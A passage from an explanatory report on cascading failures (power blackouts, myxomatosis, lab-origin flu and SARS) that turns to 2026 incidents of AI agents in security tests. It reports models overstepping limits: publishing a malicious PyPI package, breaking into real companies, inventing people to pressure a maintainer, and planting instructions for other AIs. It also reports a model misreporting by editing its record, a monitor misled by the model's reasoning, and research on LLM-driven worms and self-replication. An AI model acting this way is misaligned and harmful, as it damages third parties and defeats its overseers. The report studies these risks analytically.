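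Manual control was far too slow to respond in the last half-minute. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Additional heavy spinning generators alone would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

The blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, though the government and some experts denied that these had left the grid vulnerable (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel found no single cause. Fixed power factor operation clearly made matters worse, but Spanish rules permitted it, and solar and wind plants with suitable controls can regulate voltage very quickly. Several large conventional generators also failed to provide the expected reactive power at least 75% of the time, and faced no financial penalty.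 The evidence therefore points more to weak rules on voltage control than to renewable energy itself.

The two blackouts have different results on the switch-off test. In Ohio, the loss of the first line at 3:05 did not meet the test, because a modest cut in demand during the next hour could have prevented most of the harm. In Spain, the last link was lost 27 seconds after the Granada trip, too quickly for anyone to intervene. An AI agent scheduling solar plant output could have contributed to the initial voltage rise through a routine change, and switching it off afterwards would have made no difference.

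### Branching models and very large blackouts

Engineers have tried to estimate R for power grids from records of ordinary failures. In *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data With a Branching Process* (2012), Ian Dobson grouped one American utility's line outages by time. A gap of more than an hour marked the start of a new cascade, and shorter gaps separated the generations within a cascade. R is then the number of outages after the first generation, divided by the total number of outages. If 100 initial outages led to 20 more, and those to another 5, R would be 25/125, or 0.2.

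Most cascades in such a model are small, but the chance of a huge one rises steeply as R approaches 1. If the number of new failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution and R is 0.5, the chance that one failure grows to more than 100 is less than one in a billion. When R is 1, that chance is about 8%, and about 0.8% of cascades exceed 10,000 failures. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed* because extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve.

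Dobson and co-authors found a similar pattern in 15 years of North American blackouts. They suggest that grids tend to drift toward R = 1. Rising demand uses up spare capacity until a large blackout prompts investment, and the new capacity then encourages heavier use.

The pattern alone does not prove this explanation. Large differences in storm severity could also produce it, since a hurricane can bring down hundreds of lines even if their failures hardly spread. A model with a constant R also fits the 2003 blackout poorly, because generators tripped much faster toward the end. Dobson's data show a milder version of the same problem, with later generations of outages causing more new ones than the first did. A branching model is therefore more useful for estimating how often cascades reach a given size than for predicting what will happen after a particular line fails.

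### Do linked networks collapse more easily?

Power stations rely on communications equipment, which itself needs power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) studied this kind of mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their model has two networks, and each node depends on a single partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. Removing some nodes disables their partners, which can cut off other nodes, whose partners then fail too.

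Suppose the links are random and each node has four on average. Under the paper's equations, the two networks collapse when about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail at random. Just before that point, about 31% of each network is still working, and just after it almost nothing is. Linking the networks makes them collapse more suddenly and after fewer failures. A single network of the same kind shrinks gradually and does not fall apart completely until 75% of its nodes have failed.

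Korkali and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017). In a real grid, the loss of one line can overload another far away and leave the lines next to it unharmed, so failures do not simply pass from a node to its neighbors. Communications also help control systems relieve overloads during a cascade. When the researchers simulated power flows and this kind of control, closer links between the power and communications networks made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case.

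The two blackouts fit the critics' view better. Relays act on local measurements, so the cascades could spread without communications failing. In Ohio, the computer problem mattered because it hid the state of the grid from the operators, which fits the idea that good information prevents cascades. In Spain and Portugal, dependence between the networks caused trouble mainly after the collapse, when people were trying to restore power.

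### Restoring power

Most large power stations need electricity from outside to start up. After a total blackout, operators must either bring power in from a neighboring grid or begin with the few plants that can start alone, a procedure known as a *black start*. Each of these plants supplies a small, separate section of the grid, called an island. Operators gradually add customers and other generators, keeping supply and demand in balance, then match the islands' frequencies before joining them.

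In 2025 Spain used both methods and drew power from France and Morocco. Power Peak Digest reports that eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 3:30 p.m., three hours after the collapse. Attempts to start islands in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas failed, so operators brought power in from neighboring zones. Solar plants that they could not control made some islands unstable. According to Power Magazine, voice communications also failed at local network companies and power plants, but the national grid operators' systems kept working.

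Portugal restored its transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4:00 a.m. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, says that 99.95% of demand had been restored by 7:00 a.m. Restoration took longer in 2003, when parts of the United States had no power for four days and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The grids could recover within days because the relays had protected most of the equipment from damage. A power station that has tripped safely can usually run again once it has power and somewhere to send its output, whereas NotPetya left Maersk with thousands of computers to rebuild.

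### Deaths, costs and a longer outage

The Task Force cites estimates that the 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost 18.9 million working hours, and its output fell by 0.7% in August. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected at that time of year, and estimated about 90 additional deaths, most from disease. The Spanish business federation CEOE estimated that the 2025 blackout cost Spain about €1.6 billion. News reports linked at least five deaths to the 2025 blackout, some from the fumes of a household generator.

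If lost business counts as damage, the 2003 blackout passed SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and the estimated deaths in New York alone exceed the law's threshold of 50. To reach $100 billion, the blackout would have had to cost 10 to 25 times as much as it did in the United States. It would have been hard to reach that level by spreading further, since the blackout already covered so many people, but a much longer outage could do it.

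The harm from a blackout would probably grow faster than its length. A hospital can run on its own generator until the fuel runs out, but fuel deliveries depend on pumps, phones and clear roads. Water systems lose pressure, food spoils, and batteries in home medical equipment run down. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no grid power for almost 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 additional deaths in roughly the first five months. The outage did not cause all of them, since the storm also destroyed homes and roads.

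A cascade alone would probably not keep a large grid down for that long. *Business Blackout* (2015), a scenario by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, assumes that an attack physically damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States. The blackout affects 93 million people and leaves some areas without power for weeks. The estimated cost to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, so destroying several at once could cause shortages long after operators had restarted the rest of the grid.

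Recovery also gets harder if it does not start quickly, because the backup batteries at substations and phone masts run down. The European panel recommended that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of backup for voice communications that do not depend on public networks.

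## Diseases that spread from a single release

Diseases have reached a larger scale than computer worms, crashes or blackouts without anyone directing them, sometimes after people released them. This is partly because a disease can travel wherever its hosts go, and new susceptible hosts keep being born. A blackout stops at the edge of the connected grid, and a worm stops when it runs out of computers with the right flaw.

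### Myxomatosis in France, 1952

Myxomatosis is a disease caused by a virus that fleas, mosquitoes and other biting insects carry between rabbits. The virus causes a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit. When it infected European rabbits with no previous exposure, it killed more than 99% of them.

In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a French physician and bacteriologist, infected two wild rabbits with myxoma virus to control the rabbits on his estate at Maillebois, in northwestern France. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the virus spread through wild rabbits across Western Europe, Britain and Ireland, despite strenuous efforts to stop it. Rabbit numbers fell by an estimated 90% to 95% in France and 99% in the United Kingdom. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* notes that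 the loss of rabbits in Spain, to myxomatosis and a later disease, left less food for the Iberian lynx.

Some people helped the virus spread. Many landowners regarded rabbits as pests, and somebody deliberately brought the disease to Britain in 1953. By the switch-off test, Armand-Delille's two rabbits were probably enough to cause most of the losses in France, but he shares responsibility for the British losses with whoever brought the disease there. A worm gets no comparable help from the people whose computers it could infect.

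Australian scientists released the virus several times in the 1930s and again in 1950, and each time it spread poorly. It seemed to have died out by November 1950, but a month later it reappeared and swept across southeastern Australia, where floods had allowed mosquitoes to breed in normally dry country. One estimate put rabbit deaths in the tens of millions, though the scientists who made it said they had little to base it on. The extra mosquitoes probably raised R from below 1 to well above it, so the earlier failures had shown only what R was in the places and seasons of the trials.

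### The influenza virus that came back

H1N1 influenza viruses disappeared from humans in 1957, when a pandemic strain replaced them. In May 1977, H1N1 appeared almost simultaneously in three parts of northern China. It reached the Soviet Union by November and soon spread around the world. In February 1978, 3,280 cadets at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 76% of the total, fell ill with it within nine days.

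In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) compared a surface protein of the 1977 virus with the same protein in strains from 1947 to 1957. The closest matches came from 1948 to 1951 and differed in only four of 566 amino acids. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so a virus that had been circulating unnoticed for more than 25 years should have changed much more. The obvious explanation is that someone had kept it in a freezer. The patients' ages fit this explanation, since the virus mainly affected people aged 26 or younger, and many older people still had immunity from the H1N1 viruses of their youth.

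How the virus got out is much less certain. Rozo and Gronvall think the most likely cause was a trial in which researchers gave people a live vaccine, or deliberately infected them to test one. An outbreak of a different H1N1 virus at a US army base in 1976 had revived interest in such vaccines. China and the Soviet Union had tested live influenza vaccines in the years before, and many samples of the 1977 virus had a trait typical of viruses weakened for vaccine use.

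The most direct evidence is secondhand testimony. C. M. Chu, a former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, told the virologist Peter Palese that the virus came from vaccine trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Rozo and Gronvall cite no documents from the trials.

The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident at the time because the Soviet and Chinese laboratories it consulted said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for years. Their statements are weak evidence, since a laboratory responsible for the outbreak would have had good reason to deny it. Rozo and Gronvall also argue that a single accident would not have produced nearly identical viruses in three places at once. But *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* reports genetic differences suggesting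 that the release came about a year before anyone detected the virus. In that time, the virus could have spread from a single source to all three places. Rozo and Gronvall think a deliberate release as a weapon is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes a WHO meeting in April 1976 where experts urged extreme caution over live vaccines based on the army-base virus, because the vaccines might spread to other people or animals.

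### How large was the 1977 release?

In a letter titled *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, Furmanski objected to Rozo and Gronvall's conclusion that no laboratory accident had ever caused a global epidemic. Furmanski argued that if the virus came from a laboratory and nobody meant to release it, it hardly matters which laboratory was responsible. In their *Reply*, Rozo and Gronvall said that giving the virus to thousands of soldiers probably provided a "substantial head start", unlike an escape from one laboratory.

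Even with R above 1, a chain of infections from one person can easily die out by chance, but a thousand separate chains would almost never all die out. If Chu was right, the 1977 epidemic is evidence that an unintended release can spread worldwide, but it does not show that one infected person would have been enough.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate below 5 per 100,000 people, compared with about 6 for ordinary seasonal influenza. The rate appears to come from US records. If it held worldwide, fewer than 210,000 people would have died in a population of about 4.2 billion. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, say only that estimates of global deaths vary widely.

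A death toll near 210,000 would be thousands of times SB 53's threshold, but only about 2% of the threshold for a global catastrophe. That figure would cover only the first epidemic. Descendants of the 1977 virus kept circulating until 2009, and nobody has a reliable count of the deaths they caused.

### SARS in Beijing, 2004

The coronavirus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 in the epidemic of 2002–2003. After the epidemic ended, several people caught the virus in laboratories. Only one of them, a graduate student at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing who fell ill on 25 March 2004, is known to have infected anyone else.

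Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, reconstructed what happened next. The student infected her mother, who died, and a 20-year-old nurse who treated her in the hospital. The nurse infected five more people: her parents, her aunt and two patients in her ward. Doctors first thought the nurse had an ordinary lung infection and then suspected tuberculosis. They considered SARS only on 19 April, after a new chest X-ray, and a blood test supported the diagnosis two days later, four weeks after the student fell ill.

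The delay gave the virus many opportunities to spread. According to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004), seven hospitals had treated or assessed patients in open wards, and two patients had traveled long distances by train. Officials closed the institute on 23 April and quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui province. Nobody fell ill after 19 April. The outbreak totaled 11 cases, including another researcher who fell ill in April and two who, investigators later found, had been infected in February. None of those three infected anyone else.

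The quarantine prevented the five people infected by the nurse from starting another generation of cases. It came too late to prevent their own infections, because all five had caught the virus by 12 April. The chain had grown from one case to two and then to five, so two more generations at the most recent rate would have added about 44 cases.

The eight people in the chain caused seven infections, an average of about 0.9 each. Any chain that starts with one case and dies out has one fewer infection than it has cases, so its average is below 1 and doesn't show that SARS was barely contagious. Most estimates of R for SARS in 2003, before control measures took effect, were between 2 and 4.

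Luck may have helped as well. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* counts six laboratory infections after the 2003 epidemic, including one each in Singapore and Taiwan. Five of the six people infected nobody. If each had caused an average of 1.5 new cases, following a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least five infecting nobody would be about 0.3%. With the same average but the very uneven spread described earlier (k = 0.1), it would be about 55%. SARS was known for superspreading, so the lack of further cases from these five is less surprising than the first figure suggests, and is weak evidence that the next laboratory infection would be harmless. Quarantine in Singapore and Taiwan may also have reduced the spread.

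### Why SARS stopped and the others did not

Differences in R do not explain the outcomes. The equation for how far an epidemic spreads gives an R of about 1.9 for an outbreak that infects 76% of a fully susceptible group. This is a rough estimate for the Air Force cadets, who lived close together. For myxomatosis, the equation gives an R of 2.6 if 90% of rabbits caught it and 4.7 if 99% did. These values are also rough, because the rabbits died over several seasons, but they overlap with the estimates for SARS.

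| | Myxomatosis, 1952 | Influenza, 1977 | SARS, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cases | Two rabbits | Unknown, possibly thousands | Four laboratory workers, one of whom started a chain |
| Estimated R before controls | About 2.6 to 4.7 | About 1.9 in one academy | About 2 to 4, from the 2003 epidemic |
| Susceptible pool | Nearly all wild European rabbits | Mainly people aged 26 or younger | Nearly everyone |
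| Detection | Easy to recognize in sick rabbits | Perhaps a year after release | Four weeks after the student fell ill |
| Response | Failed | Did not stop the spread | Isolation and quarantine |

SARS had the largest pool of susceptible people, since hardly anyone was immune, but it caused by far the fewest cases. The size of the pool limits how many people an outbreak can infect, and the SARS outbreak ended long before it approached that limit.

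The timing of infectiousness mattered more. People exposed to SARS were not infectious until they had symptoms, so officials who found them during the incubation period could isolate them before they infected anyone. SARS also spread mainly through close contact, which kept the number of people to trace manageable. Influenza can spread before symptoms appear, and the 1977 illness was usually mild enough to be mistaken for ordinary flu. Myxomatosis was easy to recognize, but nobody could quarantine millions of wild rabbits or stop fleas from moving between them.

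SARS also spread slowly enough for people to respond. The nurse caught it on 31 March and infected others between 8 and 12 April, so each generation of infection took about ten days. The four-week delay in detection therefore allowed only two further generations. The Slammer worm, by contrast, took no more than ten minutes to infect nearly every computer it could reach.

Containment still depended on noticing the outbreak while it was small. Beijing's 2003 epidemic began with several infected travelers and spread through multiple hospitals, causing 2,521 probable cases, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004). Isolation, contact tracing and quarantine eventually stopped that outbreak too, but only after daily hospital admissions for SARS had exceeded 100. By 2004 the city had an emergency manual and doctors who had seen the disease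 before.

### Hosts that nobody can patch overnight

A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day, though WannaCry and Conficker showed that many owners do not install it. Vaccination is slower because someone has to make the vaccine and give it to each person or animal, and immunity takes time to develop. France vaccinated both farmed and wild rabbits against myxomatosis, but the vaccine did not spread between rabbits, and every new litter added unvaccinated animals.

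Births also explain why an old influenza virus could cause a new epidemic. After 1957, more people were born each year who had never been exposed to H1N1, and by 1977 more than half of the world's population was aged 26 or younger. The frozen virus could spread among them without having changed. Similarly, WannaCry infected new computers that companies had set up from old copies of Windows.

Registering one web address stopped most new copies of WannaCry from doing harm, and a five-second pause in trading affected every E-mini trader at once. Diseases have no such central control, so health officials have to interrupt each chain of infection separately. In 2004, that meant quarantining 862 people over nine reported cases, or almost 100 for each case, which would be very hard to repeat for an outbreak of 100,000 cases. Deaths also can't be reversed, whereas a company can rebuild a ruined computer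 from a backup.

### Evolution toward milder disease, and back

Unlike computer worms, which normally stay the same unless somebody rewrites them, biological viruses mutate as they copy themselves, and the versions that spread best become more common. The virus that causes myxomatosis is the best-documented example, because scientists kept the original strains and could compare them with later ones in laboratory rabbits that had not evolved resistance.

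The original virus killed most rabbits within 13 days. Within a few years, the most common strains in Australia killed 70% to 95% of laboratory rabbits, usually in 17 to 29 days. Suppose insects can pick up the virus from the eighth day of infection onward. A rabbit that dies on day 12 is then infectious for about 5 days, while one that dies on day 20 is infectious for 13. If insects bite both rabbits equally often and pick up the virus equally well, the slower strain has an R 2.6 times as high. But the mildest strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them.

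The rabbits evolved as well. At Lake Urana in Australia, the share of rabbits killed by the same test strain fell from 90% to 26% over seven annual outbreaks. In Britain, rabbits tested in 1966 were only slightly more resistant than laboratory animals, but by 1976 nearly 80% of those from the same location survived. This resistance came far too late for most of the rabbits alive when the virus arrived, and evolution this slow would offer people little protection during a new epidemic.

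The virus stopped getting milder as rabbits became more resistant, because a strain then had to be more aggressive to stay infectious for long in the same animal. In 1981 almost 36% of the British samples belonged to a group that killed 95% to 99% of laboratory rabbits, and fewer than 2% belonged to a group that killed 50% to 70%. Most of the 20 viruses collected in Spain between 1992 and 1995 were also highly lethal, although Kerr and colleagues caution that those tests used a different method.

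The myxoma virus has also evolved to spread among hares, in which myxomatosis had been rare for decades. A form adapted to hares emerged in Spain in 2018 and, according to *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV*, caused a marked decline in the Iberian hare population. It has since infected brown hares in Austria and Hungary.

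## AI agent runs of 2026 that left harmful code behind

In July 2026, an AI model working on a security exercise published harmful software on the open internet, and the software ran on real computers without further help from the model. Unlike a worm or virus, it did not copy itself. A few weeks later, Anthropic described an experiment in which AI agents with conflicting tasks attacked one another with self-replicating programs, though only on a handful of test machines.

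### A harmful package on a public registry

Three of Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The case closest to self-spreading harm involved Claude Mythos 5.

The test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Mythos 5's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise, had misunderstood each other. As is usual in such tests, the model ran without the safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using it for cyberattacks.

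A document inside the exercise told a fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful package under that name so that the company's simulated computers would install it. According to a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September, the model chose this plan within its first 70 actions. It then took more than 1,300 actions to get an account on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which people install most Python software. Opening an email account required a phone number, and at one point the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy one with.

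The package went online on 18 July, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed *credentials*, the passwords or keys that give access to other systems. Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database, although it had no prior information about the company.

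PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. According to the journalist Hakan's *Edition 14* (2026), the registry's public records show that PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication. Anthropic says PyPI's security systems did this automatically, while the Austrian news report Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert from Vienna with spotting the package and warning about it.

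Anthropic itself did not find the run until 24 July, when it searched old test records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Six days would have been far too slow to stop a worm like WannaCry.

### What the package did without the model

If someone had switched Mythos 5 off as soon as the package appeared, the 15 systems would still have installed it, and the code would still have sent the security company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up. But the most serious harm, the intrusion into the database, would not have happened, because the model had to be running to use those credentials.

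Mythos 5 kept working long after that and was preparing another harmful package when its session timed out. Switching it off at that point, as the switch-off test strictly requires, would not have undone any of the harm, but nothing it had left behind was growing.

The package could not spread from one machine to another, so its R was zero. Each of the 15 systems fetched it from PyPI. It could still have reached more systems for as long as it stayed online. At 15 installations an hour, it would have reached 360 systems in a day, though even that may be too high because a scanner is unlikely to install the same package repeatedly. A worm that began with 15 machines and doubled every hour would reach about 250 million in the same time, if it could find that many.

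Hakan considers a worse case, in which 1% of the downloads of a popular package with a similar name had gone to the harmful package instead. The popular package had about 778,000 downloads that day, so the harmful one could have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials on the first day. The 1% is a guess, and probably a high one. The harmful package had 19 downloads that day, or one for every 41,000 of the popular one, although it was available only briefly.

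### The other break-ins

The rest of Anthropic's incidents depended even more on models that kept acting. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It took user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and installed a remote-control script, which does little unless someone sends it commands.

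Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but an error in the test software kept the task open. The model broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and changed the machine's settings to make it easier to access. Those settings might have helped a later intruder, but they could not spread.

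Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of these records for Claude to review. The first search had also relied on AI and had missed the records containing the fourth incident, so the wider search may have missed something too. The four incidents came from seven runs.

METR agreed to investigate all four, with access to the transcripts and permission to discuss confidential matters with Anthropic's employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a separate and much lighter review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It is based only on the company's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of what happened in these runs.

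### Messages for later agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behavior in its own security tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of them, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

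In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. If the code had been approved, it could have reached many more victims than the PyPI package did, because users tend to install a program's updates without checking them, as NotPetya's first victims did.

The agent also left messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. In them it explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. One run therefore affected later runs without any single agent staying active. Each step still required AISI to start another agent on the same challenge. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, which ended the chain.

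Mythos 5 also tried to plant instructions where it expected other people's AI systems, outside the test, to read and carry them out. Some purpose-built AI worms use the same method. AISI found no real-world harm from Mythos 5's attempts, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

### Three agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote self-replicating code. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had to translate one shared program, each into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each worked on its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

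Every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing its work. Agents locked one another's accounts and left scripts running that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic calls the malware self-replicating and increasingly aggressive, but reports no copies outside the test machines. The experiment could show that agents will write such code, but it had too few machines to show how far the code would spread.

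Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or had not ended after four hours. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually settled the conflict within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, but that figure overstates how peaceful it was, because in some episodes one agent won by force before giving the others their access back.

Anthropic says a behavior it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but the setting was artificial. The agents had incompatible instructions and enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. At an ordinary company, someone would probably notice within four hours if three programmers were overwriting one another's work.

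If all three agents had stopped in the middle of a fight, the accounts would have stayed locked and the scripts would have kept shutting down programs, so some of the harm passes the switch-off test. But the conflict escalated because the agents kept writing new attacks in response to one another, and the scripts alone would only have repeated the same damage. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, switching the agents off early would have left more damage behind than letting them finish, because they went on to remove their malicious code, apologize and ask for a human to intervene.

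In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system with limited capacity, and they installed background programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent's requests made it harder for the others to get through, which probably gave them a reason to send more. Programs like these can keep running after the agents that installed them have stopped.

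The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents themselves carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Switching off the agents would have ended the attack, but the PyPI package and the scripts could keep doing harm without the agents that had made them.

### What the models were trying to do

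In July, Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' instructions had led them to expect a simulation. In September, it maintained its conclusion about goals but no longer treated those instructions as much of an excuse. It attributed the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

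Mythos 5's reasoning shows why the first account was too generous. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

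The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. This suggests that the model was not simply mistaken, since better evidence should then have changed its behavior. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

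The behavior looks like persistent pursuit of an assigned task rather than a hidden aim. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models kept trying to solve their exercise and did not try to hide what they had done. Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit, which would be strange if its aim were to attack real companies. When researchers reran the internal research model with a working way to quit, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

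In AISI's tests, after someone publicly challenged its code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. AISI concluded that this deception was a by-product of the agent trying to complete its task.

A model can therefore commit a seeding act without any aim beyond the current run. Once the package was on PyPI, its effects depended on what its code did and who installed it, not on why the model published it. The model's reasons do matter for prevention. A reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This run had nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start might have had little effect by the end.

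The model's reasoning could also mislead the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed those statements and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says the monitors it has since built to block such actions in real time catch them reliably.

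Newer models did better in simulations based on these incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the simulations tried to provoke bad behavior. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

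## Experiments with AI programs and instructions that copy themselves

Several experiments in 2026 tested self-copying directly. In some, an AI model broke into computers and set up working AI models there, which could then attack more computers. In others, pieces of text spread by persuading one AI agent after another to pass them on. Nothing that Anthropic's models left on the open internet in July 2026 could copy itself. Anthropic's agents did write self-replicating malware during conflicting tasks, but it had only a few test machines to infect.

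### A worm that plans its own attacks

The worms of 1988 to 2017 carried attacks that their makers had chosen in advance. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that used a large language model to analyze each machine it encountered and devise an attack (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The model was *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run it, and small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. The worm therefore didn't depend on any AI company's service, so no company could cut it off.

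The researchers ran 15 trials of seven days each on an isolated network of 33 machines, a mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices. They gave the machines weaknesses common in real company networks. Nobody guided the worm after it started. On average, it identified about 31 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It spread through about five generations of copies in the average trial and seven at most.

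When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed its own copy of the language model there. On weaker machines, it installed a program that sent its queries to a GPU machine the worm already controlled. The victims' machines supplied the computing power, so the attacker paid nothing for new infections. But the worm needs to find some machines with capable GPUs, which are much rarer than ordinary computers.

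Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours on average, whereas Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. If each generation grew by the same factor, 20 copies in five generations would imply an R of about 1.5. That figure applies only to a small network that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, and the worm may have spread faster at first and slowed as targets ran out.

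The researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide and built in ways to contain it. On a real network, security staff would have had days to notice such a conspicuous worm. A criminal's version would presumably be harder to spot, so the trials are little evidence of how long such a worm would survive against people trying to remove it.

### Fixed and adaptive worms

Patching the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited blocked that route of infection, and neither worm could devise a new one. An adaptive worm can infect more machines, because it can spread to any machine with a weakness that it can find and use.

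Suppose there are 20 possible weaknesses, each present on 5% of machines independently of the others. A fixed worm that uses one of them can infect 5% of machines, while an adaptive worm that can use all 20 can infect 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If every owner repairs the weakness that the fixed worm uses, that worm can no longer infect any machines, but the adaptive worm can still infect 62%.

An adaptive worm can also learn about new weaknesses after its release. In Guan and colleagues' trials, the worm read public security notices and exploited three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after the cutoff for the model's training data. Many computers were still unpatched when WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released a patch, and a worm that acted within days of a public notice would find more.

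Using a language model to plan each attack makes a worm more flexible, but also slower and easier to notice. The worm has to run the model for each attack, and it usually has to move a large file to each machine that will run the model. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that one of the smallest useful models, with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), takes up 768 megabytes even when compressed. Small models also make mistakes, such as repeating an attack that has already failed.

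At 38 hours per doubling, the worm would spread from one machine to a million in about a month. Defenders would have time to capture and study it, which they did not have with Slammer, but no single patch would stop it. Guan and colleagues instead suggest improving detection of AI-driven worms, separating parts of a network more strictly, and using similar AI systems to find and repair weaknesses first.

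### From 6% to 81% in nine months

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly AI models are improving at self-replication. Researchers at Palisade Research, a US organization, told each model to break into a server and install a complete, working AI model on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

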